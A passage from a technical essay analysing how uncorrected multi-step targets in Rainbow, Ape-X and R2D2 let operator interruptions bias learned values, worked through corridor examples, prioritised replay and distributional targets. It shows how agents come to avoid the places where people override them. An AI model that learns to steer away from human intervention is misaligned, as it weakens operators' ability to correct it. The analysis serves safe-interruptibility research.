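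The maximum at the end is the Q-value of the greedy action in $s_n$. That Q-value satisfies the same equation, with another $n$ rewards and another maximum, and so on. Unrolling the equation produces a particular way of behaving, which for $n=3$ begins as follows:

- step 0: the given action
- steps 1 and 2: the behaviour policy
- step 3: the greedy action
- steps 4 and 5: the behaviour policy
- step 6: the greedy action

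Rowland and colleagues prove in general that, for a fixed target policy, the uncorrected n-step target has as its fixed point the value of a policy that alternates $n-1$ steps of the behaviour policy with one step of the target policy. In these agents, the target policy is greedy with respect to the biased values, since the agents have no others.

With $n=1$ every step is greedy and the fixed point is $Q^*$. With $n=3$ the behaviour policy makes two out of every three later decisions, and with $n=5$ it makes four out of five. If the window is as long as the episode, the agent learns the behaviour policy's return. The $n$-step update is biased, but it shrinks the distance to its fixed point by a factor of $\gamma^n$ instead of $\gamma$. *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning* (2020) describes this trade-off as often worthwhile in practice.

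Bootstrapping can turn a harmless bias into a harmful one. In the corridor where "retreat" leads back to the fork, with the detour still worth 8 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the true value of "short" is 9. Retreating is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so an imposed retreat has an advantage of −1.9, and the bias is 0.9 × 0.5 × (−1.9), or about −0.86. After one round of updates from the true values, the estimate for "short" is about 8.14, still higher than the detour's 8. In the next round, however, the interrupted episodes bootstrap from 8.14 instead of 9, and the estimate drops to about 7.80. It settles at 7.74, so the agent takes the detour.

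Ghanem and Ghogho bound this build-up. For ordinary n-step targets, the error at the fixed point is at most the largest single-window bias divided by $1-\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it can reach about 34 times that bias for three-step targets and about 20 times for five-step targets. These are worst cases, in which the agent suffers the largest loss in every window. The factor is smaller for five-step targets because they bootstrap less often, but each window also has more interior actions that can add to the bias.

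### A fork further from the interruption

We now return to the undiscounted corridor in which "retreat" ends the episode, but with the fork moved back. Let $k$ be the number of moves from the fork to c, counting "short", so $k=1$ is the original corridor. In each cell between the fork and c, the only sensible action is to walk on, and the agent always does.

If the window is no longer than the distance to c ($n \le k$), a window that starts at the fork doesn't include the action at c, so bootstrapping from true values would give no bias. At the fixed point, however, the bootstrap uses learned values, and the result depends on whether $k$ is a multiple of $n$. If "short" is step 0, the action at c is step $k$. When $k$ is a multiple of $n$, that step is greedy, so the agent goes forward and "short" has a value of 10. Otherwise the behaviour policy chooses the step, half of the visits end in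 a retreat, and "short" has a value of 5.

| Moves from the fork to c ($k$) | $n=1$ | $n=3$ | $n=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The detour is worth 8, so the agent chooses it wherever the table has a 5.

With $k=4$ and three-step targets, a window that starts at the fork covers "short" and two moves along the corridor, and ends one move before c. All its rewards are 0 and it contains no overridden action. It bootstraps from the value of walking on to c, which is 5, so the target at the fork is 0 + 0 + 0 + 5. The agent learned that value from windows that contained the operator's retreats, so the override still affects the decision at the fork.

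With $k=3$, the window ends at c. The target takes the maximum over the values of the two actions there, 10 and 0, so the interruption does not affect the target. If one corridor had forks at both distances, a three-step agent would take the short route from the nearer fork and the detour from the fork one cell further back. This difference depends only on how the distances line up with the window length, and nothing in the task explains it.

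That lucky alignment depends on people interrupting in only one place. Suppose instead that the corridor has ten cells, that the operator may impose a retreat in each with probability 5%, and that the reward of 10 comes at the end of the last one. The one-step value of entering the corridor is still 10. The three-step value is computed with greedy actions in cells 3, 6 and 9 and the behaviour policy's actions in the other seven, so it is 10 × 0.95⁷, or about 7.0. The five-step value is 10 × 0.95⁸, or about 6.6. Both multi-step agents take the detour, even though the probability of interruption in each cell is far below the 20% needed to change the choice when only one cell has interruptions.

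The regular pattern in the table also appears only with targets of one fixed length. Peng's Q(λ), another common uncorrected multi-step method, averages targets of every length, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ for each extra step. *Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (Harutyunyan, Bellemare and colleagues, 2016) shows that if Peng's method converges, its limit differs from the optimal values unless the behaviour is always greedy. *Gated Q-learning* (Daley, 2026) proves for a wider family of methods that the fixed point is the value of a mixed policy. For Peng's version, this policy independently follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ at each step, and the greedy policy otherwise. "Short" would then be worth $10(1-\lambda p)$ at every distance. With $\lambda = 2/3$, which makes the average target three steps long, that is about 6.7. The values in the table's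 three-step column have the same average, but Peng's method spreads the error evenly over the distances.

### From exact tables to large agents

All these values are for an agent that stores a separate number for every state and action, learns from a fixed behaviour policy and trains until those numbers stop changing. Rainbow, Ape-X and R2D2 do none of these things. Ghanem and Ghogho state the same limits for their theorems, which do not cover neural networks, the delayed network copies that agents bootstrap from, or errors from finite data.

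A neural network would probably smooth out the alternation between 5 and 10, because neighbouring cells look alike. In an extreme case, the network distinguishes c from the other cells but gives every earlier cell the same value. If the agent visits those earlier cells equally often, three-step targets average 5 for the cells one and two moves before c and 10 for the cell three moves before it. For cells further back, the target equals the shared value, so they don't change it. The shared value therefore settles at (5 + 5 + 10)/3, or about 6.7, and with five-step targets it settles at 6. Both are below 8, so the agent would take the detour at every distance. A real network can tell many of the cells apart, so its values should fall between this case and the table.

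The agent's own exploration also adds interior actions. If the agent retreats from c by chance in 5% of the visits that the operator doesn't interrupt, the two-step value of "short" falls from 5 to 4.75. The operator then needs to interrupt only about 16% of visits, instead of 20%, to change the agent's choice. Random moves in the cells between would lower the values further, including those listed as 10 in the table. We could not tell from the learned values alone how much of the loss came from the operator.

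The data also change as the agent learns. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that a slight change in the Q-values can drastically change the greedy policy from one update to the next. In the corridor this happens when the value of "short" crosses 8. Afterwards the agent rarely returns to c to collect new evidence, so chance matters more. Suppose the operator interrupts 15% of visits, which is below the threshold, and the memory holds 20 visits. In about 17% of cases, at least five of the 20 will have been interrupted, which is enough to send the agent down the detour, where it may stay for a long time.

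Some evidence suggests that the bias survives in neural networks. Yang and colleagues estimated their version of the sum during training on two simulated tasks, one with a robot arm and one with a robot hand. The bias was usually larger with three-step targets than with two-step ones, and performance fell with long windows. They computed the bias from the network's learned values, not the true ones, so its exact size is uncertain. In a very long maze task with a simulated humanoid, Abraham and colleagues found that n-step learning got worse as $n$ grew. In both studies the unwanted interior actions came from earlier data collection, and no operator overrode the agents. According to the formula, the source of these actions should make no difference, but neither group tested this.

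## Rainbow: three-step targets in a single agent

Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, combined six published improvements to DQN in one agent:

- Three-step targets replace one-step targets.
- The network learns a probability distribution over returns instead of only their average.
- Random noise in the network's weights replaces random actions as the means of exploration.
- Prioritised replay draws surprising records from the memory more often than others.
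- Double Q-learning uses the current network to pick the bootstrap action and an older copy of the network to value it.
- A "dueling" network estimates the value of a state separately from the advantages of the actions in it.

### The target

For each action, Rainbow's network outputs the probabilities of 51 possible returns, spaced evenly from −10 to 10. The Q-value is the average of these returns weighted by their probabilities, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

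Call the possible returns $z_1, \dots, z_{51}$. To build a target for $(s_t, a_t)$, Rainbow looks up the distribution for the greedy action in the state three steps later. It then moves each $z_i$, along with its probability, to

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 z_i.$$

The moved values rarely match the 51 allowed values, so Rainbow splits their probability between the nearest allowed ones. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the network's distribution predicts the target distribution.

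The mean of the target distribution is the ordinary uncorrected three-step target, except where values beyond ±10 are clipped, so the corridor arithmetic also applies to Rainbow's Q-values. Hessel and colleagues do not correct for the two interior actions, and the main text of their paper does not discuss the mismatch, though later papers do. In *The Nature of Temporal Difference Errors in Multi-step Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2022) note that the fixed point of Rainbow's update differs from the target policy's return distribution. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lists Rainbow among the methods that combine uncorrected multi-step targets with a replay memory, and deliberately uses the same combination.

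### What the three-step target contributes

Hessel and colleagues call $n$ a sensitive setting. They tried 1, 3 and 5, and found that 3 and 5 both did well early in training but 3 was best by the end. We would expect this if the bias from interior actions grows with $n$ and matters more once the agent's own estimates are good. But longer targets are also noisier, and we can't tell from this comparison whether bias or noise explains the result.

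Hessel and colleagues also removed each of the six parts in turn. Multi-step targets and prioritised replay were the two most important, and the full agent beat the versions without them in 53 of the 57 Atari games. Removing multi-step targets hurt both early and final performance. The early loss occurs because one-step targets carry rewards back more slowly. The final loss surprised them more. The one-step version should have overtaken the full agent by the end if the bias of multi-step targets had outweighed their benefits, but it did not.

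The full agent's scores were the best published at the time. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human expert, its median score was 223% when games began with a random number of idle moves, and 153% when they began from positions in human games. DQN's medians were 79% and 68%.

These results show that uncorrected three-step targets are worth using in Atari games that nobody interrupts. The size of the bias cannot be determined from these results, because no version of the agent corrected for the interior actions.

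### Mismatched actions when nobody interrupts

Even without an operator, Rainbow's interior actions often differ from those its current greedy policy would choose, partly because the data is old. The memory holds the last million transitions, and the agent updates its network once every four actions, so the oldest transitions come from a network that is 250,000 updates out of date.

A single update can change the greedy action in many states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this in two agents related to Rainbow. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for a variant of R2D2. In the game Pong, it kept changing in about 5% of states per update even after the score had levelled off. The paper did not measure Rainbow, and the rates can't simply be added up over many updates, because a later update may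 change an action back.

The other reason is the noise in the weights. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, 2017) replaces each weight in certain layers with $m + \sigma\epsilon$, where the network learns $m$ and $\sigma$, and $\epsilon$ is a random number that the agent keeps redrawing. The agent always takes the action with the highest value under the perturbed network, so Rainbow's actions vary even though its ε-greedy exploration rate is zero. The network can learn to shrink the noise, and faster in some states than in others.

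Fortunato and colleagues also added noisy weights to A3C, an on-policy agent with multi-step targets. They kept its noise fixed throughout each window, so a single policy chose every action in the window and the updates stayed unbiased. Fixing the noise in this way would not make Rainbow's targets unbiased, because Rainbow redraws the noise and updates the weights many times between collecting a window and replaying it.

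These mismatches may do little harm. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* suggests that the changes probably tend to be between actions with nearly equal estimated values, and reports fewer changes when the gap in value between the best two actions is larger. If the estimates are roughly right, such actions have advantages close to zero and, by the advantage formula, add little bias. This may be part of why Rainbow does well without a correction. An operator's override need not be close in value to the best action, so good Atari scores are weak evidence that Rainbow would work well with interruptions.

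Rainbow's short window limits the damage from a single interruption. Each action lasts four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, so three steps cover a fifth of a second. A person who takes the controls for one second replaces about 15 actions. The target for the agent's last free action includes the rewards from only the first two, then bootstraps as if the agent were back in control. Two wasted actions may be harmless in an open part of the game but very harmful beside a cliff. If the person repeatedly intervenes in the same places, the loss can also accumulate through bootstrapping, as it did in the corridor.

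### An interruption in a distribution of returns

Suppose we train Rainbow on the original corridor, where the operator imposes "retreat" on half of the visits to c. (Rainbow clips rewards to between −1 and 1, but we ignore this to keep the corridor's numbers.) The three-step target distribution for "short" puts all its probability on 10 in uninterrupted episodes and on 0 in interrupted ones, so the network learns to give each of these returns a probability of one half.

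An agent that learns only averages would store 5, a return that never occurs, but Rainbow represents the two outcomes separately. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017), which introduced this way of learning distributions, lists the preservation of separate peaks as an advantage. But the paper's greedy policy still maximises the average, and so does Rainbow's, so Rainbow takes the detour, as the two-step agent did.

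The distribution also does not show what caused the low peak. It would look the same if the corridor floor collapsed on half of the visits, and the agent would then be right to avoid the corridor. A low peak can also reach "short" through bootstrapping when the override lies outside the window. With one-step targets, the distribution for "short" would have a single peak at 10.

### What a correction would require

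We can correct a target for ordinary Q-values by multiplying rewards by importance ratios. Tang and colleagues show that this fails for distributions, where the ratios have to multiply the probabilities instead.

In the corridor, the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for "forward" and 0 for "retreat". If we multiply the probabilities by this ratio, half of the targets put a weight of 2 on a return of 10, and the other half have no weight. On average, this gives a probability of 1 on 10, which is correct. If we multiply the rewards instead, half of the targets put their probability on 20 and the other half on 0. The average is still 10, but the distribution includes a return of 20, which no policy can earn. Rainbow would also get the average wrong, because its largest allowed return is 10. It would move the probability on 20 down to 10, and the average would fall back to 5, the same as with no correction.

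Tang and colleagues build a distributional version of Retrace, a correction method that limits how large the ratios can get. Their version starts from the current distribution and adds a weighted adjustment for each step of the window. They prove that it converges to the target policy's return distribution if that policy is fixed. In their small test problems, the uncorrected method settled between the return distributions of the target policy and the behaviour policy.

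Each adjustment depends on the rewards earned earlier in the window, because they determine which returns the probability is assigned to. With ordinary Q-values, these earlier rewards cancel out. A corrected Rainbow would therefore need the separate rewards in each window as well as the interior states and actions.

A correction would not necessarily need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which weight noise makes hard to calculate. Rainbow's target policy is greedy, so the ratio is 0 for every non-greedy action and at least 1 for every greedy action. With ratios capped at 1, the agent only has to check whether each logged action is the one it would now choose. Daley points out that with a greedy target policy, this whole class of corrections becomes trace cutting. In an interrupted corridor episode, the window would end at c, and the target would be the distribution for "forward", with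 its single peak at 10.

### Prioritised replay and its importance weights

Rainbow already multiplies its updates by something called importance-sampling weights, which is easy to mistake for a correction of this kind. The weights come from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, and they correct for how often the agent draws a record from its memory. The method works as follows:

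1. A new record enters the memory with the highest priority so far, so that the agent is likely to replay it soon.
2. For each update, the agent draws record $i$ with probability $P(i) = p_i^{\omega} / \sum_k p_k^{\omega}$, where $p_i$ is its priority. Rainbow uses $\omega = 0.5$, so a record with four times the priority of another is twice as likely to come up.
3. The agent compares its current estimate with the record's target and saves the size of the error as the new priority. The original method uses the absolute difference between the two, and Rainbow uses the KL divergence.
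4. The agent multiplies the update by the weight

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \cdot P(i)}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of records in the memory. It then divides the weights in each batch by the largest one.

The exponent $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction, and Rainbow raises it from 0.4 to 1 over training. At $\beta = 1$, a record that the agent draws three times as often as another counts a third as much each time. The average update is then the same as if the agent had drawn all records equally often, apart from the effect of rescaling each batch.

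That average still includes every override in the memory. If half of the records for "short" include an imposed retreat, the fully weighted target averages 5. Correcting with the importance ratio $\rho$ would give 10, but $w_i$ can't make this correction because its formula doesn't include either policy's probabilities. The two have similar names because both are uses of importance sampling, as *SACn* describes them.

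*Prioritized Experience Replay* describes off-policy correction as separate from its method and complementary to it. It mentions that a designer could use $\rho$ as the weight or multiply the priority by it, but Rainbow does neither.

### How priority may amplify rare interruptions

Judging from its formulas, Rainbow should replay rare interruptions disproportionately often, though nobody appears to have tested this on interrupted agents. Suppose the operator imposes a retreat on only 10% of visits to c. Most windows that start with "short" then have a target of 10. The occasional target of 0 is far from the agent's prediction, so its window gets a high priority and is replayed more often than under uniform sampling. While $\beta$ is below 1, the importance-sampling weights only partly correct for this.

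We can calculate where the learned distribution settles if $\beta$ stays fixed, the priorities are up to date and the weights are not rescaled within batches:

| | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted share of the records for "short" | 10% | 10% |
| Interrupted share of the draws | 25% | 34% |
| Interrupted share after weighting | 18% | 10% |
| Learned value of "short" | 8.2 | 9 |
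| Share of interrupted visits at which the agent switches to the detour | 12% | 20% |

The true value for a greedy agent is 10. The uncorrected target lowers the learned value to 9, and partly corrected priorities lower it further, to 8.2. If interruptions were the usual case, the priorities would raise the learned value instead, because the uninterrupted windows would be the surprising ones. A one-step learner would have neither problem here, because an interruption at c doesn't make any of its targets for "short" surprising.

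Hessel and colleagues suggest that the KL divergence may be a more robust priority in noisy environments, because it can keep shrinking even when returns are random. In this example, it shrinks mainly for the common outcome. Once the network has learned that a return of 0 has 10% probability, a target of 0 still has a divergence of about 2.3, compared with 0.1 for a target of 10. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in priorities based on the absolute error, which favour noisy records even when the estimate is already close to the average target.

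The nearest experimental evidence comes from a test of rare, large drops in reward. In *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026) trained one-step agents on five simplified Atari games. They lowered 2% of the positive rewards by 30 points and raised the others slightly to keep the average reward the same. In four of the games, prioritised replay did far worse than drawing records evenly. In Freeway, for example, its average score over training was 1.8, compared with 49.1 for even drawing, and in Space Invaders it was 19.6, compared with 73.9. In Breakout, prioritised replay did slightly better.

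They then used the priorities only to choose a group of records with the same action and a similar state, and drew evenly within that group. This raised the scores to 38.6 in Freeway and 75.6 in Space Invaders, which suggests that replaying the rare losses too often had caused much of the damage. Rainbow differs from these agents in its targets, its loss and its priorities, so the size of the effect may be different there. Even with interrupted windows, their method would only restore the proportions in the memory, which would give a value of 9 in the corridor.

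Rainbow's schedule raises $\beta$ to 1 only at the end of training. By then the agent may already have switched to the detour, and, as before, it would be slow to switch back.

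## Ape-X: hundreds of actors with different exploration rates

Rainbow gathers all its experience with a single actor, a program that plays the game. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X, which spreads the work over many machines. Ape-X has 360 actors, each playing its own copy of the game, and one learner, which trains the network. The actors send their experience to a shared memory of about two million transitions, and each fetches the latest copy of the network about every 2.8 seconds.

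Ape-X keeps Rainbow's three-step targets, prioritised replay, double Q-learning and dueling network. It learns ordinary Q-values instead of distributions and explores with random actions instead of noisy weights. After five days of training per game, its median score was 434% of the human level when games began with idle moves and 358% when they began from positions taken from human play, about twice Rainbow's scores. But Ape-X trained on 114 times as many frames as Rainbow, so we can infer little about the targets from this comparison.

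Horgan and colleagues acknowledge that their targets use "a multi-step return with no off-policy correction", which in theory could harm the value estimates. They respond that each actor follows a different policy, which makes the experience varied, and that prioritised replay picks out the most useful parts of it.

### How many windows contain a random action

Each actor explores at its own fixed rate. With $N$ actors numbered from 0 to $N-1$, actor $i$ takes a random action with probability

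$$\varepsilon_i = 0.4^{\,1 + 7i/(N-1)}.$$

A three-step window has two interior actions, so at least one of them is a random draw with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon_i)^2$.

| Actor | Exploration rate | Windows with a random interior draw |
|---|---|---|
| Noisiest | 40% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way down | 8% | 15% |
| Middle | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Greediest | 0.07% | 0.13% |
| Average over all 360 | 6.3% | 11% |

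The average assumes that all actors contribute equally and that the learner samples evenly from the memory. It also counts random draws that happen to pick the greedy action. Without those draws, the average is about 8% in a game with three actions and 11% in a game with 18.

These windows make up a larger share of the data for non-greedy actions than for greedy ones. The greedy actors nearly always start a window with the greedy action, so most evidence about the alternatives comes from the noisy actors, who are also likely to act randomly later in the window. Among windows that start with a non-greedy action, 35% contain a random interior draw. The uncorrected target therefore tends to penalise non-greedy actions.

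The effect appears in the original corridor, where "short" leads to a reward of 10 unless the agent retreats at c, and the detour is worth 8. Suppose that Ape-X's actors explore at the fork and at c, that their random moves don't affect the detour, and that nobody interrupts them. If the greedy route is "short", all the actors visit c, about 3% of the visits end in a random retreat, and the learned value of "short" is 9.7. If the greedy route is the detour, most visits to c come from actors with high exploration rates, about 10% of the visits end in a random retreat, and the learned value of "short" is 9.0.

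If an operator also imposes a retreat on a share of the visits, an agent that already prefers the short route keeps to it until the operator interrupts about 18% of visits. An agent that already prefers the detour switches to the short route only if the share is below 11%. Between 11% and 18%, the agent stays with whichever route it preferred first. A single actor with a constant exploration rate would not show this effect, so the variety of actors adds a separate distortion.

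### How old the data is

The actors add about 12,500 transitions a second to a memory that typically holds 2,035,050, so a transition stays for about 163 seconds. The learner makes 19 updates a second, so the oldest transitions come from a network about 3,100 updates out of date, compared with 250,000 in Rainbow. Each Ape-X update uses 512 transitions and each Rainbow update uses 32, so the difference in training is smaller than the difference in update counts. Even a new transition may come from a network about 50 updates old, because the actors refresh their copies of the network only every few seconds.

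Horgan and colleagues argue that experience goes out of date more slowly than the gradients that some other distributed systems share, as long as the learning algorithm handles off-policy data well. An uncorrected three-step target only partly meets that condition. In their work on policy churn, Schaul and colleagues compared the greedy actions of an R2D2 variant before and after up to 100 updates. The share of states whose greedy action had changed rose quickly within tens of updates and then levelled off, usually between 20% and 60%.

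If Ape-X behaves similarly, even its greediest actor produces many mismatched windows. Assuming disagreements at neighbouring steps are independent, a disagreement rate of 20% per state would mean that 36% of three-step windows contain an interior action that the current greedy policy would not take. At a rate of 60%, the share would be 84%. Random exploration accounts for mismatches in only 0.13% of that actor's windows.

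As in Rainbow, many of these mismatches may reduce reward only slightly. Schaul and colleagues studied Catch, a small game whose true values they could calculate, and found that late changes in the greedy policy mostly affected states where the choice of action made no difference. The noisy actors, however, choose their random actions without regard to value.

### Does prioritisation remove the bias?

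Prioritised replay changes how often the learner uses a target, but not the target itself. The priority depends on the uncorrected target, so a surprisingly low reward raises the priority equally whether it came from a real hazard or from an actor's random move. Schaul and colleagues, who introduced prioritised replay, also offer a version that uses only the rank of each error and is less sensitive to outliers, but Ape-X bases priority on the size of the error.

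Suppose the actors are 360 robots, each in its own copy of the corridor. Horgan and colleagues propose similar applications, such as farms of robot arms and self-driving cars. An operator watches 72 of the robots and makes them retreat on half of their visits to c. If all the robots visit c equally often and we ignore their own exploration there, 10% of the windows for "short" have a target of 0 and the rest a target of 10. Because the robots share one memory and one network, the interruptions also change the values that the other 288 robots use.

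A theorem from Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, lets us calculate the result. They prove that prioritised sampling has the same average effect on training as even sampling with a different loss. If the original loss is the squared error, the new one is proportional to

$$|\text{error}|^{\,2+\omega(1-\beta)},$$

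where $\omega$ is the priority exponent and $\beta$ is the exponent of the importance-sampling weights. Ape-X sets them to 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the power 2.36. A power of 2 would give the average target, and a higher power gives more influence to rare targets far from the others.

The learned value of "short" is the $Q$ that minimises

$$0.9\,(10-Q)^{2.36} + 0.1\,Q^{2.36},$$

which is about 8.3, compared with 9 under even sampling. With these priorities, the agent switches to the detour when the share of interrupted visits passes 13%, instead of 20%. Rainbow raises $\beta$ to 1 during training and so removes this extra distortion by the end, but Horgan and colleagues report a single setting of 0.4.

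The calculation also supports their reply in some cases. If 90% of the visits ended in a retreat, uniform sampling would give "short" a value of 1, and Ape-X's priorities would raise it to 1.7. The priorities give rare successes extra weight too, which helps when one actor out of hundreds discovers something good. But if the operator overrides every visit to c, all the targets for "short" are 0, and no method of sampling them can produce the right value.

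Prioritized sampling may also increase the share of windows with random actions among the learner's draws. If errors in those windows are typically five times as large as in the others, the windows make up 25% of the draws instead of 11%, and they still carry 18% of the weight after the importance-sampling correction. Nobody has reported the actual error ratio for Ape-X.

Which windows the learner samples matters more in Ape-X than in Rainbow because Ape-X has more data than it can use. Its learner processes about 9,700 transitions a second and uses each one 0.8 times on average, compared with eight times in Rainbow. Even with uniform sampling, it would never use nearly half of them. Rainbow gives every new window the highest priority so far, whereas Ape-X's actors calculate a priority from their own copy of the network before sending the data. An unexpected interruption therefore gets a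 high priority immediately, while an uneventful window may be removed from memory before the learner uses it.

### What the actors throw away

The learner also lacks the information that it would need to correct a target. The appendix by Horgan and colleagues describes how an actor assembles a three-step window:

1. The actor opens an entry with the current state, the action it chose and its Q-values for that state.
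2. At each step, it adds the new discounted reward to a running sum and updates the accumulated discount.
3. After three steps, it combines the entry with the state it has reached and its Q-values there.
4. It calculates the priority and sends the window to the shared memory.

The stored item therefore has the first state and action, the summed reward, the accumulated discount and the last state. It leaves out the interior states, the interior actions and their probabilities. From this item, the learner can't determine whether the actor departed from the greedy policy, and it can't end the window early because it doesn't have the separate rewards. It also can't estimate the bias with the formula from Yang and colleagues, which uses the Q-values of the interior actions.

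Other items in the memory contain some of the missing information. Each item's key identifies the actor and the time step, and a new window starts at every step. The next two windows from the same actor therefore start with the two missing actions and the states in which the actor took them. Ape-X's learner does not look them up, but a redesigned one could.

The separate rewards are harder to recover, because the learner would have to work backwards through overlapping sums from the end of the episode. The longest training episodes last six minutes at an actor's normal speed, but the memory keeps each window for less than three. The exploration probabilities are easier to recover, because each actor's rate is constant and its Q-values at the time, if the memory keeps them, show which action was greedy. None of this information gives the probability that a person would step in.

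An override could also cause a logging error. In the published pseudocode, the actor records the action it selected. If a safety system replaced that action before it reached the environment, the actor would record the wrong action, and even one-step Q-learning would lose its guarantee.

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), also from DeepMind and published a month before Ape-X, shows that a large distributed agent can keep this information. Its actors send the learner every state, action and reward, along with the probabilities their policy gave to the actions. The learner uses these probabilities to compute capped importance ratios, which correct for policies that are only several updates out of date. IMPALA reached 250,000 frames a second, about five times Ape-X's rate. It takes experience from a queue, whereas Ape-X stores two million transitions, but a few extra actions, rewards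 and probabilities would take up very little space compared with the images of the game screen.

### What the experiments show about the bias

Horgan and colleagues did not compare different window lengths or test a correction, so their experiments measure the bias only indirectly, if at all.

The main scaling test in "Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay" used agents with between 8 and 256 actors, trained on six games for 35 hours. Scores consistently rose with the number of actors, although the learner made the same number of updates. The paper attributes this to better exploration. Adding actors hardly changed how often random actions entered the windows. If the exploration formula stayed the same, random actions entered an average of 14% of windows with eight actors and 11% with 256. But the data became more recent, because more actors filled the memory faster.

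"Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay" tested recency separately from variety by running 32 actors and storing every transition eight times. We estimate that this cut the age of the oldest data from about 14 minutes to under two, matching the age with 256 actors. Scores did not match the 256-actor agent's, and duplication sometimes made them worse. In another test, larger replay memories, which hold older data, gave slightly better scores in most games. If old interior actions had been a serious problem, we would expect fresher data to help and larger memories to hurt. But both changes also altered how many distinct experiences the memory held, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

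"Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay" also reports an experiment that replaced the full range of exploration rates with six fixed values. The full range did slightly better overall but was not needed for good results. Both versions mixed actors with different rates, so the comparison does not show how much random interior actions harm performance.

The comparison with uniform replay most directly tests the reply that prioritisation made uncorrected targets safe. If that were true, an agent without prioritisation should have done badly. With 256 actors, prioritised replay was equal or better in seven of nine games and uniform replay was better in the other two. Both versions improved as the number of actors grew. Uncorrected three-step targets evidently work in many Atari games without prioritisation.

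### Longer windows in later versions

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) reduced the exploration but lengthened the windows. Its 128 actors explore at rates from 10% down to 0.1%, and the memory holds both one-step and ten-step transitions. A ten-step window has nine interior actions, so 61% of the noisiest actor's ten-step windows contain at least one randomly drawn interior action. The average over all actors is 16%, which is higher than in the original Ape-X even though the actors explore less.

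A quarter of each training batch comes from recordings of an expert human player, so the ten-step targets also include actions the player chose. Pohlen and colleagues conclude that the bias from the expert data helped in some games and hurt in others. They can't attribute this to the targets alone, because the version without demonstrations also omitted a training term that rewards imitation and used a different exploration schedule.

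*REDAR* (Ayanthi, Priyasad and colleagues, 2026) uses Ape-X's target with seven actors to train an agent that decides how strongly an image classifier should preserve old knowledge each time it learns new classes. The paper sets $n$ to the number of decisions in a training episode, so every target runs to the end of the episode and never bootstraps. The learned values therefore describe the exploring actors' returns, not those of the greedy policy. Each decision has 49 options, so a random draw rarely matches the greedy choice.

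## R2D2: five-step targets, recurrent memory and the return of corrections

R2D2, short for Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN, keeps Ape-X's many actors and single learner but adds memory to the network. One layer passes a list of numbers, called the recurrent state, from each step to the next, so the Q-values can depend on earlier screens as well as the current one. In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues (2019) trained R2D2 with 256 actors. It uses five-step returns instead of Ape-X's three-step returns, and its discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 100 steps away keeps 74% of its value.

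### The target

Rainbow clips rewards to keep them on a common scale across games. R2D2 leaves the rewards alone and compresses the values instead, with the function

$$h(x) = \text{sign}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1\big) + 0.001\,x.$$

The network outputs compressed values. To build a target, the learner undoes the compression, adds the rewards and compresses the result again:

$$y_t = h\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{4} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^5\, h^{-1}\big(Q^-(s_{t+5}, a^*)\big)\Big), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s_{t+5}, a).$$

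Here $Q$ is the current network and $Q^-$ is an older copy, as in double Q-learning. The formula does not adjust for the four interior actions.

The compression makes the agent more sensitive to occasional interruptions. In the original corridor, an uninterrupted visit gives "short" a target of $h(10)$, or about 2.33, and an imposed retreat gives it $h(0) = 0$. If the operator interrupts half of the visits, the network learns the average, 1.16, which corresponds to an uncompressed value of about 3.7, compared with 5 without the compression. The detour's value of 8 becomes 2.01, so the agent switches to the detour when more than about 14% of visits are interrupted, instead of 20%. If all the rewards were 100 times as large, the threshold would be about 11%, because $h$ flattens out as returns grow. These figures ignore discounting. With one-step targets, the compression would do no harm here,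 since every target for "short" would be $h(10)$.

### How much the longer window contributed

R2D2 reached a median score of 1920.6% of the human level on the 57 Atari games, compared with 434.1% for Ape-X, and beat the human level in 52 of them. Kapturowski and colleagues also trained a version without recurrence that kept the five-step targets, and it reached 589.2%. The changes other than recurrence therefore raised the median by about 155 points, and recurrence raised it by another 1,331.

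The split might differ if the parts were added in another order, since a longer window could help a recurrent network more than an ordinary one. But the 155 points also include the effects of the new discount factor and the compression, so R2D2's record scores are weak evidence for five-step targets in particular.

### Four interior actions instead of two

If R2D2's actors explore at the rates Horgan and colleagues set for Ape-X, about 19% of its five-step windows contain at least one random interior draw, compared with 11% of three-step windows. For the noisiest actor, the shares are 87% and 64%. Excluding random draws that pick the greedy action, the five-step average across actors is about 14% in a game with three actions and 18% in a game with 18.

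An override also affects more targets. Five steps last a third of a second at Atari speed, so when a person takes over for a second, the target for the last action the agent chose beforehand includes rewards from four imposed actions, compared with two in Rainbow.

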